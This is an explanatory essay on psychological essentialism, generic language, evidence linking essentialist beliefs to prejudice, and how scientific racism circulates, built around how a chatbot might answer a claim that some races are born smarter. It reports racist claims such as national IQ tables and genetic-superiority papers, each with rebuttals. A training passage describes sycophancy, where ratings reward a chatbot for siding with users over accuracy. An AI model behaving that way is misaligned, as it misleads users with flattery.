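# How AI models should respond to essentialist claims about human groups

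## What is an essentialist claim about a human group?

An essentialist claim about a human group is a statement that the group has some trait because its members share a deep, inborn nature. People make such claims about men and women, races, nations, religions and social classes, and they now make them to chatbots too. Psychologists have studied the beliefs behind these claims since the late 1980s. Research on how an AI model should respond to them is far newer, and much of it concerns other beliefs, especially conspiracy theories.

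Suppose a user types, "Some races are just born smarter. The IQ data prove it." (IQ is a score on a standardised intelligence test, scaled so that the population average is 100.) The message combines several claims, and a reply that treats them as one will probably get at least one of them wrong. Knowing what psychologists mean by an essence helps to separate them.

### What people believe when they essentialise

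Medin and Ortony's *Psychological essentialism* (1989) sets out the basic idea. As Ahn, Kalish and colleagues summarize it, people act as if the members of a category have an essential property that determines who belongs and causes the features everyone can see. In this way of thinking, whatever makes an animal a tiger also gives it stripes.

The words "act as if" matter because this is a theory about how people think, and it leaves open whether tigers or nations have essences at all. The psychologist Susan Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, calls essentialism a cognitive bias and says she is not making a metaphysical claim about the world. The essence is a placeholder, meaning that a person can feel sure that something inside a dog makes it a dog without knowing what that something is. Researchers therefore test for the belief indirectly. In one task that Gelman describes, children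 hear about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit, and are asked whether it will want carrots or a banana. By age four or five, they tend to choose carrots.

Gill and Mendes (2016), in *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority*, credit Rothbart and Taylor (1992) with extending the idea to people. Rothbart and Taylor argued that we often mistake social categories, especially gender and ethnicity, for natural kinds such as gold, whose inner structure causes its colour and other properties. They focused less on which traits people ascribe to a group than on where people think those traits come from. Someone who says "Of course he's competitive, that's how men are made" is explaining the man's competitiveness by a hidden cause shared by all men, whereas "He's competitive" only describes him.

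*Psychological Essentialism in Young Children* (Stedman, Spalding and Gagné, 2025) quotes a fuller definition from Gelman's book *The Essential Child* (2003). Someone who essentialises a category thinks it has a true nature that nobody can observe directly. They also think the category is real: it is natural, people discovered it rather than invented it, membership predicts other things about an individual, and its boundaries mark a real division in the world. Gelman's examples are "boy", "girl" and "intelligence", the last of which is relevant to the user's message.

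Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a category share a deep, inborn nature that makes them what they are and explains how they behave. The word "inborn" makes this definition slightly too narrow, because Gelman points out that people could also think of an essence as something a child takes in early, through mother's milk or contact with the land.

An essentialist claim need not cover "how they behave", because some people think a group's essence determines only its members' bodies. The anthropologist Francisco Gil-White asked people in Mongolia about a Kazakh infant adopted by Mongol parents. Gill and Mendes report that nearly all of them said the child would be a Kazakh and look like one. Many expected it to act like a Mongol, but others expected it to have a Kazakh character too, even though it had never met a Kazakh. Andreychik and Gill later named the narrower belief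 bio-somatic essentialism and the wider one bio-behavioural essentialism. A claim that some groups are born smarter than others is bio-behavioural.

Essentialism differs from both stereotyping and prejudice. A person can hold the stereotype that Italians are talkative without having a view on why. Prejudice is a negative attitude towards a group or its members, but people who hold the essentialist belief that Asians are inherently better at mathematics may mean it as a compliment.

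### Naturalness and uniformity

People essentialise some groups much more than others. Kampourakis and Fux (2025), in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, describe what they call the first systematic study of this, published by Haslam, Rothschild and Ernst in 2000. The researchers collected nine elements of essentialism from philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. Forty students then rated social categories on all nine. Each student rated half of the forty categories, which included two from each of twenty domains, such as races, religions, occupations, personality types and diets. The researchers used principal component analysis to find which ratings rose and fell together, and the nine elements fell into two clusters.

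One cluster is usually called naturalness. A category scores high on it when people think the category has sharp boundaries, is natural rather than artificial, is hard to leave, has always existed in much the same form, and has features that every member must possess. The other is uniformity, which psychologists also call entitativity. A category scores high on this when people think that its members are alike, that you can infer a lot about a person from their membership, that members share an underlying reality despite surface differences, and that belonging to the category rules out belonging to others. Race and ethnicity scored relatively high on naturalness.

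A person can see a group as natural without seeing its members as alike, or the reverse. For example, you might think the difference between the sexes is entirely natural and still think women vary as much as people in general. You might also find the nuns of a strict order very alike without thinking anyone is born a nun.

Forty students is a small sample for a theory of human categories, though Haslam's group found the same two-part structure in a later study of beliefs about women, Black people and gay men. A more serious objection comes from the psychologist David Hamilton, who argues that uniformity should not count as essentialism, since people can see a group as uniform because its members grew up in similar circumstances or made similar choices. Gill and Mendes agree, and the objection seems right for the purpose of answering a chatbot's user. The claim "Catholics vote alike because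 they hear the same sermons" may well be false, but it doesn't attribute an inborn nature to Catholics, and evidence about genes would not refute it.

Claims that a group's members are all alike are still worth noticing, because believing that groups differ by nature encourages them. In an experiment by Hoffman and Hurst, participants read about fifteen individuals from two fictional groups, the Orinthians and the Ackmians. In one group, 80% worked in the city and 20% raised children, and in the other the proportions were reversed. Personality traits were the same across the two groups, but participants judged the child-raising group to be more caring and the city-working group more assertive. This effect was stronger when the experimenters had described the groups as different species.

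Psychologists disagree on how many components essentialism has. The proposals Gelman lists range from four components to eleven. Nearly all psychologists include naturalness, which is the component that "just born" expresses.

### When genes fill the blank

People have taken the placeholder essence to be blood, the heart or the brain, and Kampourakis and Fux note that DNA is now a common choice. Genetic essentialism is the belief that genes are a group's shared inner nature. In 2011, Dar-Nimrod and Heine described four habits of thought that go with this belief, and *Essentially biased* (Heine, Dar-Nimrod and colleagues, 2017) restates them.

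When people hear that a trait is genetic, they tend to think it cannot change. A teacher who attributes poor children's low marks to their genes may see little use in extra lessons. People also tend to treat the gene as the only cause, as when someone credits DNA for a country's champion runners without considering altitude, training or prize money. They also tend to see people as belonging to separate groups whose members are much alike. Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race will always be more alike genetically than two people of different races, which is false. Finally, people tend to assume that a genetic trait is natural and therefore acceptable. For example, someone who believes men are unfaithful by nature may think it harsh to blame them for it.

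A person can think that genes matter without being a genetic essentialist. Someone who believes that genes account for part of the variation in height, and childhood diet for some more of it, has none of the four habits. The user's claim about IQ resembles a more careful one, the hereditarian hypothesis, which is the claim that average differences between racial groups in intelligence test scores are partly genetic. That hypothesis has its own problems with the evidence, but it is limited to average differences and a partial genetic cause. The user has dropped both qualifications, and the phrase "just born" rules out any other cause.

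### Four statements that sound alike

A measured average difference is a finding that samples from two groups had different average scores on a test. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, produces many such findings. El Español's *Crece la brecha de género en los resultados de PISA* (2026) reports that boys did better in mathematics and girls in reading in the 2025 round, and that the gender gap had grown since 2022. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that American students outperformed those of most countries in reading and science. Neither result shows why the averages differ. Sawchuk's article also reports that reading scores fell in most industrialised countries within three years. That is much too fast for a change in people's inborn nature to be the cause. The drop shows that a whole nation's average can change for other reasons, though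 it doesn't prove that a gap between two groups has no inborn part.

A generic is a generalisation that doesn't specify a quantity, such as "boys like trucks". Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) explain in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* that the noun in a generic refers to the category as an abstract whole. No single grammatical form marks a generic, so listeners have to rely on tense, context and tone. For example, "a boy doesn't cry" is generic, but "a boy cried at the bus stop" is not. Generics are hard to argue against because counterexamples don't refute them; "boys like trucks" survives a boy who hates trucks. A generic can also be true without reflecting any essence, as with "Muslims celebrate Ramadan" or "Black people face discrimination", but listeners, especially children, often still infer that the group has an inborn nature.

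An essentialist claim, in the strict sense, is a causal claim about a group's inborn nature. Establishing one requires evidence that separates the effects of what people are born with from those of how they grow up, and average test scores alone cannot do this.

A conclusion about how people should be treated is a further step, and it requires a value judgment no matter how much data there is. Two people could agree that some children are born slower at reading, yet one might want to spend less on teaching them and the other might want to spend more.

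The table gives the same four statements for four kinds of group. The charity figures are invented.

| Group | Measured average difference | Generic | Claim about inborn nature | Conclusion about treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Boys outscored girls in mathematics in PISA 2025 | Boys are good at maths | Boys are born with a head for numbers | Engineering courses should prefer boys |
| Nationality | American 15-year-olds outscored those of most countries in reading | Americans read well | Reading is in American blood | Publishers should hire Americans first |
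| Religion | In one city, Hindus give more to charity than their neighbours | Hindus are generous | Hindus inherit a giving nature | Only Hindus should run the city's charities |
| Class | At one school, poorer pupils get lower marks | Poor children struggle at school | Poor children are born slow | Money spent on their schooling is wasted |

People do believe claims like those in the inborn-nature column, even about religion and class. Gelman describes a study of Chilean kindergarteners in which the better-off children, unlike the poorer ones, consistently said that poverty is inherited and does not change with age. In Northern Ireland, children aged eight to ten, mostly those at religiously segregated schools, essentialised the difference between Catholics and Protestants.

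The user's message has four parts. "The IQ data" refers to a measured average difference. "Some races are smarter" is effectively a generic, because it doesn't specify how many people in those races are smarter. The user could mean that one race's average is a few points higher, or that nearly everyone in one race outscores nearly everyone in another. "Just born" is the essentialist claim. With "prove it", the user infers an inborn cause from the scores, but this inference fails because a gap between two averages would look the same whatever had caused it.

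The user hasn't drawn any conclusion about how to treat anyone. They may be about to, or they may have seen a chart online and half believe it. A chatbot that answers as if they had called for segregated schools is responding to a claim they didn't make.

### Agreeing, deflecting and correcting

A model agrees with an essentialist claim when its reply accepts the claim, even implicitly. For example, if the user then asks which race is the smartest and the model ranks them, it has agreed without writing "you're right". Acknowledging that researchers have measured a gap in test scores is not agreement, because the gap isn't the essentialist part of the claim.

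Deflection is a reply that avoids the claim by refusing, changing the subject or offering only general remarks about respect. A typical example is "Intelligence is complex, and every person deserves dignity." Both halves are true, but neither addresses the "just born" part of the claim. Calling the message racist without saying more is also deflection. It is blunter, but it gives the user no more reason to think the claim is false.

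Correction is a reply that says what is wrong with the claim and gives evidence. For this message, it might accept that there is a gap in averages, explain that the gap alone isn't evidence of its cause, and describe what research into the cause has found. Many replies are mixtures, and one that opens with a line about respect before giving the evidence is still a correction.

The way companies train chatbots could push a model towards any of the three responses. They first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which includes both genetics textbooks and forums where people rank the races. They then train it on sample conversations with good answers. Finally, people, or other models following written guidelines, rate its replies, and further training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. People like hearing that they are right,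 so their ratings can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, which pushes the model towards agreement. Companies also train their models not to produce hateful material, and the easiest way for a model to comply is to avoid anything with "race" and "IQ" in the same sentence. The scientific writing in the original text pushes the model towards correction, as do raters and guidelines that reward accuracy. Nobody can tell from the training method alone which response a particular model will give, so researchers have to send it messages like this one and read the replies.

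## Why do people hold essentialist beliefs, and do those beliefs cause prejudice?

A user who thinks some races are "just born smarter" is relying on a habit of thought that children show before they start school and that is useful for learning about animals. Whether children also apply it to races or religions depends partly on where they grow up and, probably, on how the adults around them talk.

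### How the beliefs form

The psychologist Marjorie Rhodes gives an example from home in *How child essentialism contributes to prejudice*, an article on BOLD, a website about children's learning. Her three-year-old son knew that dolphins are mammals even though they look like fish, but said he would pretend they were fish anyway. He understood that he couldn't decide what they really were. A child who assumes that dolphins share something deeper than their looks can learn that one dolphin breathes air, for example, and expect the same of the rest.

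Rhodes and Gelman found essentialist views of animals in children as young as three, but essentialist views of race developed only between seven and ten. By age ten, these views were common in a racially homogeneous community and much less common in more diverse ones. *The Nature and Consequences of Essentialist Beliefs About Race in Early Childhood* (Mandalaywala, Ranger-Murdock and colleagues, 2019) reports on 203 children with an average age of about five and a half. The children believed only that people inherit their skin colour and keep it, which is roughly true. So nearly every child can think in essentialist terms, but children have to learn the idea that races differ by nature in intelligence.

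People may hold essentialist beliefs partly because of how they explain patterns. In 2014 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian and Erika Salomon proposed the inherence heuristic. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, summarises it as the tendency to explain a property associated with a group by something inside the group's members. When people wonder why girls play with dolls, "girls are caring" comes to mind at once. It takes more thought to remember that toy shops put the dolls in the girls' section. On this account, essentialist beliefs can grow out of many such quick explanations, without people starting from a theory of essences.

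A chart of average test scores by race makes the same shortcut easy to take. It shows labels and numbers but not schools, incomes or history, so the first explanation that comes to mind is likely to be something about the people themselves.

### What generic language adds

Parents say things like "boys like trucks", but they rarely tell a child that boys have a hidden nature. In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested whether such generic sentences are enough to produce essentialist beliefs. They wrote a picture book about an invented kind of people called Zarpies. One version used generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), one used the label for a single individual ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"), and one left out the label ("This one sleeps in tall trees"). Three- and four-year-olds and adults read the book. The researchers then asked them questions such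 as whether a Zarpie child adopted by a non-Zarpie mother would turn out like her or like its birth mother.

Both the children and the adults essentialised Zarpies more after the generic version than after the other two. In another study in the series, the researchers led parents to hold essentialist views of Zarpies, then listened to them talk to their children. These parents used more than twice as many generics about Zarpies. Parents can apparently pass a belief to their children in this way without stating it.

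Zarpies are useful in an experiment because participants have no prior opinions about them. But this also means the results concern essentialist beliefs about a group that nobody has any reason to dislike. The researchers also did not measure prejudice.

Leslie, a philosopher, has a broader theory that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, and that we generalise from fewer cases when a property is frightening. People accept "tigers have stripes" because nearly all tigers do, yet in one study between 70% and 77% of participants also accepted statements such as "sharks attack bathers", although very few sharks ever do. Leslie suggests that this tendency evolved because someone who waited to find out what share of tigers eat people might have been killed first. If it carries over to human groups, a handful of violent crimes could persuade people that a whole nationality is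 violent. Listeners might then exaggerate the claim further, since people often accept a generic based on a few cases but assume that a generic they hear describes many.

This effect may not carry over to generics about people, though. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tasimi and others in which striking properties made people more willing to accept generics about animals and artefacts, but not about people. They also describe experiments in which some children heard that invented creatures called glippets love to play with toys, and others heard that glippets love to play with fire. The children who heard about fire were less likely to expect the next glippet to share the trait, and adults in a parallel version responded the same way. Exceptions also reduced participants' acceptance of the generic about fire more than the one about toys.

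Neufeld and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for our caution about sharks. You can know that an attack is very unlikely and still stay out of the water, because being bitten is so bad. That seems at least as plausible as Leslie's account, and it doesn't require people to overestimate how many sharks bite.

The objections to the Zarpie result matter more here. The philosopher Jennifer Saul pointed out that studies of this kind usually compare "Zarpies sleep in trees" with "This Zarpie sleeps in trees", which differ in how many Zarpies they cover as well as in grammar. In 2021, Hoicka and others made a fairer comparison, between generics like the first sentence and sentences with "many" or "most". Both led children and adults to expect that a new Zarpie would sleep in trees too, but neither made them more essentialist.

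Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, using generics about either biological or cultural properties. The generics always convinced the children that the property was no accident. But the four- and five-year-olds attributed it to the members' upbringing, while the older children attributed it to nature or upbringing depending on the kind of property. In their earlier experiments with adults, generics had a large effect on whether people thought the group was a real kind, whose members have a lot in common, and only a small effect on whether they thought something internal made it one.

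This is partly a dispute about measurement, because other psychologists might count what Noyes and Keil call belief in a kind as belief in an essence. Still, the results fit together fairly well if listeners mainly learn from a generic that there is some reason for the pattern, and then supply the reason themselves. Experiments by Nadya Vasilyeva and her colleagues support this reading. The researchers described a link between a group of children and an invented ball game. With suitable cues, both adults and five- and six-year-olds readily explained the link by the group's circumstances. Without cues, most participants gave an inner explanation, though older participants did so less often. In a later study with three- to eight-year-olds, cues about circumstances also reduced essentialist expectations.

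If that is right, a chatbot that only corrects the user's wording will probably achieve little. Changing "boys are good at maths" to "most boys are good at maths" still doesn't explain why. People may also overlook the qualifier. In a study by Leslie and others, adults judged 51% of statements such as "all ducks lay eggs" to be true, although male ducks lay none. The figure fell to 19% when the researchers first checked what participants knew about the exceptions, so some of the errors were careless. Telling the user what else could cause the pattern looks more promising.

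### From belief to prejudice

Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour are easy to confuse in this research. A belief is what someone thinks a group is like and why it is that way. An attitude, such as prejudice, is how they feel about the group. Behaviour is what they do, such as whom they hire, sit beside or share with. Experimenters often change one of these and measure another, and reviews then describe the result as evidence about "bias".

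People who essentialise race tend to be more prejudiced. *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism* lists four studies that link essentialist beliefs to anti-Black prejudice among White Americans. Pauker (2017) followed people over time in a racially diverse setting and found that their race essentialism fell together with their scores for modern racism, a subtler measure of prejudice. These studies don't show whether the essentialism or the prejudice came first. People who already dislike a group may find it convenient to think that what they see as the group's faults are inborn, and living in a diverse setting could change essentialism and prejudice separately.

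Psychologists often cite five studies that Melissa Williams and Jennifer Eberhardt published in 2008 as evidence that essentialism is harmful. Thinking of race as biologically determined made people more accepting of racial inequality in two of the studies, and less interested in getting to know people of other races in the other three. These effects were generally independent of racial prejudice. The studies therefore support the claim that essentialism can lead a person with no particular dislike of another race to care less about its members' disadvantages and about knowing them. This claim is narrower than "essentialism causes prejudice" and in some ways more worrying.

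The best evidence that essentialist beliefs can cause prejudice comes from three studies with 621 participants in total, reported in *Essentialism Promotes Racial Prejudice by Increasing Endorsement of Social Hierarchies* (Mandalaywala, Amodio and Rhodes, 2018). In the first study, adults who essentialised race more were more prejudiced against Black people, among both Black and White participants. In the other two, the researchers experimentally increased essentialist beliefs. This led participants of both races to endorse social hierarchies more strongly, and participants with stronger endorsement had more negative attitudes towards Black people.

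The proposed explanation is that people who believe races differ by nature infer that the social order is natural too, and that the people at the bottom belong there. The experimenters manipulated only the belief that races differ by nature. The evidence that endorsing hierarchy leads to disliking Black people is a statistical analysis of who scored high on both, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on that step would be.

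Rhodes's account of research with children fits the idea that essentialism leads to prejudice when people use it to explain a social hierarchy. The team had expected essentialism to make Black and White children more negative about each other's race. Instead, Black children who held more essentialist beliefs had more anti-Black attitudes, and White children's essentialist beliefs were unrelated to their attitudes. Rhodes suggests that the White children may not yet have learned the stereotypes about which group has higher status, and so may have had no hierarchy to explain.

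But essentialist beliefs are probably linked to prejudice in more than one way. Gill and Mendes studied Black people's beliefs about White people and found that those who thought White people's behaviour was inborn were more prejudiced against them. The belief that White people inherit only their appearance did not predict prejudice. The hierarchy account can't easily explain this, because White people are not a low-status group in America.

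### Beliefs about shared DNA

Some people think all humans are genetically almost identical, and others think we have very little DNA in common. Kang, Plaks and Remedios (2015), in *Folk beliefs about genetic variation predict avoidance of biracial individuals*, asked whether these beliefs affect how people react to someone who doesn't fit neatly into one race. In a survey, 449 American adults guessed, on average, that two random people share 51% of their genetic material. The paper cites a figure of 99.9% from the Human Genome Project.

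In their first study, 25 students watched videos of faces changing gradually from Black to White while the researchers recorded electrical activity at the front of the brain. Many psychologists take greater activity on the right side as a sign of wanting to avoid something. Students who guessed that two random people share little DNA showed more right-side activity while the faces were between Black and White, though this fell just short of statistical significance. The survey participants sorted Chinese, Caucasian and blended faces into racial categories, and those who had guessed that people share little DNA took longer to sort the blended ones. In a third study, participants whom the researchers had led to think that people share little DNA rated biracial people more negatively.

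That last result is experimental evidence that a belief about genes can change an attitude. But I'm cautious about calling the belief racial essentialism, because people who gave low figures for humanity as a whole also tended to give low figures for two people of the same race. They seem to have thought that everyone is genetically very different from everyone else. Also, participants in these studies never had the chance to avoid a real person, although the title uses the word "avoidance".

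### When the belief changes and the attitude doesn't

Bailey and Knobe (2023), in *Biological Essentialism Correlates With (But Doesn’t Cause?) Intergroup Bias*, expected to confirm that essentialism causes bias and then build on that result. Their manipulation changed participants' essentialist beliefs, and participants with stronger essentialist beliefs stereotyped more. But changing the beliefs did not change bias as they had predicted. The causal question still seems open, because a short experiment may be too weak to shift feelings that took years to form, and it can't rule out that a lifetime of believing something has an effect. The result does count against the idea that prejudice rises and falls directly with the belief.

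In three experiments with a total of 127 children, aged four and a half to six, researchers led some of the children to hold essentialist beliefs about an invented group. Those children shared less with the group's members but didn't dislike them.

People who think that gay people are born gay are often less prejudiced against them. The usual explanation is that we blame people less for what they didn't choose. Hardly anyone thinks people choose their race, so calling race inborn removes no blame, and it can make a group's poverty look natural. The finding about gay people is a correlation, and some people may well have adopted "born this way" because they were already sympathetic. Even so, the same kind of belief can accompany very different attitudes, depending on the group and on what people use the belief to explain.

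Essentialist beliefs about race probably make people more accepting of inequality. They may also increase prejudice, particularly against groups that people already see as low in status, but the evidence for that is mixed.

### What a reply can aim to change

The belief is the most reasonable thing for a chatbot to address when answering the message about race and IQ, because the user has made a factual claim that the chatbot can correct. The message gives much less evidence of how the user feels about other races, and almost none of how they treat their colleagues.

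Even if the reply persuades the user that the test scores don't show an inborn difference, they may still dislike the group, because the dislike came from their family or a bad experience and never depended on the claim. They may also replace a biological essence with a cultural one, since *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism* points out that people can understand race in terms of either. A user who goes from "it's in their genes" to "it's in their culture, and that will never change" keeps most of what made the first claim harmful.

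People can also start to feel or act better towards a group without changing their essentialist beliefs about it. Someone might come to like their Nigerian neighbours and invite them to dinner, but still believe that Nigerians are born with a certain character. An employer might hire fairly because the law requires it, with the same beliefs and feelings as before. So if a chatbot makes people feel warmer towards a group in a trial, the researchers won't know whether those people still think its members were born less intelligent unless they also ask them that.

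## How does scientific racism persist in everyday talk?

Scientific racism is the use of scientific language, data or institutions to present races as ranked by nature. It gives numbers and citations to people who already tend to explain group differences by something inherent in the groups' members. The user who wrote "the IQ data prove it" almost certainly got the claim secondhand, probably from a post, a chart or a friend.

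### Race science after 1945

Biological accounts of racial difference lost most of their scientific standing after the Second World War, but some of the people and institutions behind them carried on. American Nazi sympathisers founded the Pioneer Fund in 1937 to promote "race betterment", according to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *How White nationalists mobilize genetics* (Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga, 2021) reports that the fund's remnants later supported the Ulster Institute for Social Research, the psychologist Richard Lynn's think tank. The field also had its own journal, *Mankind Quarterly*, so its researchers did not always need outsiders to publish their work.

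They often argued by citing large numbers of studies. In 1966 the psychologist Audrey Shuey reviewed nearly 400 IQ studies and concluded that Black Americans were inherently less intelligent and that schools should therefore stay segregated. Three years later Arthur Jensen, a psychologist at Berkeley, argued that social programmes could not narrow the gap in IQ scores between Black and White Americans because IQ is highly heritable, meaning that much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience* calls this inference an error and describes Herrnstein and Murray's book *The Bell Curve* (1994) as a sanitised version of Jensen's claims. In 2005 Jensen and Philippe Rushton sorted the evidence into ten lines and scored each one, giving the hereditarian explanation a total of 17 points and the purely cultural one minus 7.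 The psychologist Richard Nisbett replied that almost none of this evidence could decide between the two explanations. If he is right, adding up the scores can't decide between them either.

Lynn is best known for the tables he published with Tatu Vanhanen in 2002, which give nearly every country an average IQ. Many of the figures come from tiny or unrepresentative samples, but the tables are easy to quote. Someone who has never heard of Lynn can search for "Pakistan IQ" and find a number, and AI search tools have repeated such material.

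In 2022 the Human Diversity Foundation succeeded the Pioneer Fund, with money from Andrew Conru, the American founder of the dating site Adult Friend Finder. In October 2024 *The Guardian* revealed that a network promoting race science worldwide had received years of funding from Silicon Valley. Grimes's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* (2024), an opinion article in *Scientific American*, connects this with remarks by politicians. That October, Donald Trump complained about immigration and spoke of "a lot of bad genes in our country right now". A few months earlier, the press reported that a candidate for Britain's Reform UK party had blamed sub-Saharan Africans for lowering the country's IQ. These cases show that race science has rich backers and that some politicians use its language in public, but not that more people believe it than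 ten years ago.

### How lay people come across it

Some of the newer promoters of scientific racism are amateurs. One group founded OpenPsych, a set of free online journals, because they suspected ordinary journals were rejecting their papers for political reasons. Younger people without academic posts met university psychologists and veterans of the older institutions through OpenPsych, and several became scholars at Lynn's institute.

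Most people will never read OpenPsych and are more likely to encounter the "human biodiversity" movement. The anthropologist Jonathan Marks introduced the phrase in 1995 for the view that human differences are both biological and cultural, and that race is a poor way to describe them. Online enthusiasts then adopted it for nearly the opposite view. Their main website lists over 900 articles in about 20 categories, including IQ, crime and immigration, and mixes white nationalist essays with papers from journals such as *Science*. A visitor could scroll through the list without opening anything and come away thinking the evidence must be overwhelming.

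Activists call the items they take from this material "red pills", after the pill that shows the hero of *The Matrix* what reality is like. Some are charts and pictures to post in arguments on Reddit or 4chan, and others are links to give opponents who ask for a source. Memes about women use the same style. *Feminist retroviruses to white Sharia* analyses one that recommends that white men control white women and calls any other system "anti science". Panofsky and colleagues argue that the activists' main aim is to change which ideas about race people regard as respectable. Their study is ethnographic, based on observing and interpreting what people did on these sites, so it does not estimate how many people the material persuades.

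Carlson and Harris (2020) measured one route, Twitter, in *Quantifying and contextualizing the impact of bioRxiv preprints*. They chose 1,800 heavily tweeted papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, and collected 331,696 tweets about them. They then checked how much each user's followers overlapped with those of 20 prominent white nationalist accounts, and counted users with more than 2% overlap as affiliated with the white nationalist network. That threshold was at least double the overlap found for 95% of users.

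Affiliated users made up less than 1% of the audience for 71% of the papers, but more than 5% for 182 papers, about one in ten, and more than 30% for 14 of those. Their interest was strongest in fields such as genetics, evolution, neuroscience and animal behaviour. None of the papers appeared to promote extremist views. The 182 papers got more tweets and news coverage than the rest, but other scientists cited them no more often.

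Carlson and Harris stress that sharing followers with white nationalists doesn't make someone a white nationalist. A journalist who covers the far right, for example, might share quite a few. The study also measured who tweeted about a paper, not whether they understood it or what they believed about race.

### What people do with unwelcome results

Posts on Stormfront, a white nationalist web forum, show how people reason about genetics when they have a lot at stake. In *Genetic ancestry testing among white nationalists*, Panofsky and Donovan (2019) studied posts by members who had taken commercial DNA ancestry tests. Kampourakis and Fux report that the researchers found 639 posts from 2004 to 2016 in which users revealed their results, and could identify the type of test in 153. Users expressed no hopes about their identity in 51 of these posts. The results matched users' hopes in 53 and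 were unwelcome or confusing in the other 49.

The researchers read the 2,341 posts that followed when users reported ancestry the forum disapproved of, and found that members much more often helped the person explain the results away than rejected them, according to PBS. One user who reported being 61% European was offered a drink of 61% water and 39% cyanide, but the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Genes for Racists?* reports that such exchanges were rare.

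For example, one woman on a forum wrote that a DNA test had predicted an African maternal lineage for her blonde adopted sister. Some replies dismissed such tests as a plot to prove that race doesn't exist. Others suggested that the sample was contaminated. One correctly pointed out that the test had looked at mitochondrial DNA, a tiny part of the genome that children inherit from their mothers and that has no effect on skin colour or bone structure. The people on the forum knew some genetics, which gave them more ways to protect their beliefs about race. Some of them may have had private doubts, which a study of posts can't detect.

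People who are not extremists do something similar. *Explaining the visible and the invisible* reports that participants in focus groups in Colombia picked out the ideas about genetic ancestry that supported what they already thought. Some used them to defend racial determinism, and others to challenge racist hierarchies. So when a chatbot supplies a new fact about DNA, the user may not draw the intended conclusion from it.

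### Beliefs outside the forums

For *The Nature of Race*, the sociologist Ann Morning interviewed biologists, anthropologists and undergraduates about what race is. Many sociologists regard race as a social invention, but the biologists and anthropologists she interviewed were far from agreeing on this. Ten years later, Panofsky and colleagues wrote that many biological anthropologists and human geneticists, perhaps an overwhelming majority, reject race as a genetic concept. A user who says "even scientists disagree about race" therefore has some basis for the claim, though perhaps less than when Morning wrote. But whether some races are born more intelligent is a separate question from what race is.

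Surveys tend to underestimate beliefs that people are embarrassed to admit. To get around this, Morning, Brückner and Nelson used a list experiment in *Socially Desirable Reporting and the Expression of Biological Concepts of Race* (2019). In a typical list experiment, half the participants see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone says how many statements they agree with, but not which. If the first half agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, researchers would infer that about 20% agreed with the sensitive one.

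This study estimated that about one in five non-Black Americans believed that genetic differences explain the income gap between Black and White people. Substantially fewer said so when asked directly. Women, older people and the highly educated were the most likely to hide the belief. The study measured essentialist belief, not prejudice, and did so only roughly because its statement didn't specify which genetic differences. Most people who agreed were probably thinking of something like ability, but a few might have meant that genes affect skin colour and that employers then discriminate. People who hide such a belief from an interviewer may be franker with a chatbot, though that is only a guess.

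Training in biology doesn't necessarily remove these beliefs. Hoffman and others (2016) surveyed 222 White American medical students and residents. Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, report that 40% of those in their first or second year believed that Black people have thicker skin than White people. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* lists other false beliefs from the study: that Black people have less sensitive nerve endings and tolerate more pain.

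*Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that half the medical trainees in a study held false beliefs about Black people's bodies. These trainees rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients' and recommended worse treatment for it. The other trainees rated Black patients' pain higher and showed no bias in their recommendations. The patients were fictional and the link is a correlation, so the study doesn't prove that the beliefs cause bad treatment. The beliefs are about bodies rather than character, so a doctor could hold them without disliking anyone.

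### Arguments that a chatbot's user may repeat

*Scientific supremacy* notes that even people who object morally to racist claims may find it hard to dispute the science offered to support those claims. A model that replies "That's false and harmful" often judges the conclusion fairly, but it doesn't address the user's argument.

Users often cite a real study as evidence for more than it shows. Many use a plot on which each dot is a person and genetically similar people lie close together. *Typological thinking in human genomics research* describes how activists edit and relabel these plots and present them as proof that races are distinct. The underlying data are usually genuine, and people from distant parts of the world often do form clusters. If a chatbot calls the plot fake, the user can prove it wrong by linking to the original paper. The chatbot would do better to accept the clusters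 and explain that they show nothing about intelligence.

Sometimes an essentialist claim comes directly from a scientific paper. In 2019, Dunkel and others claimed in the journal *Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences* that Jewish people's genes give them an advantage in IQ over Catholics and Lutherans. Their evidence was a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants that each have a slight statistical link to a trait. Freese and others pointed out that if the score worked as the paper assumed, the Jewish participants' IQs should have been four standard deviations, or about 60 points, above the others'. They were only slightly above average. A user can truthfully say that the claim appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but would have to know about the rebuttal to see what was wrong with it.

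Someone who says "I'm just asking whether races differ in intelligence" makes no claim that others can deny. Panofsky and colleagues see this as a deliberate way to present speculation about superior races as merely exploring hypotheses. Some people who want the question asked plan to use the answer. In 2015, for example, Emil Kirkegaard, an OpenPsych author, called on geneticists to publish polygenic scores for education by race, and argued that eugenic programmes of selective abortion or genetic engineering would need them. Others ask because they don't know. A chatbot can't tell the difference from one sentence, and if it treats the question as bad faith, it will insult some sincere users. It can instead tell the user what researchers have found in decades of studying the question.

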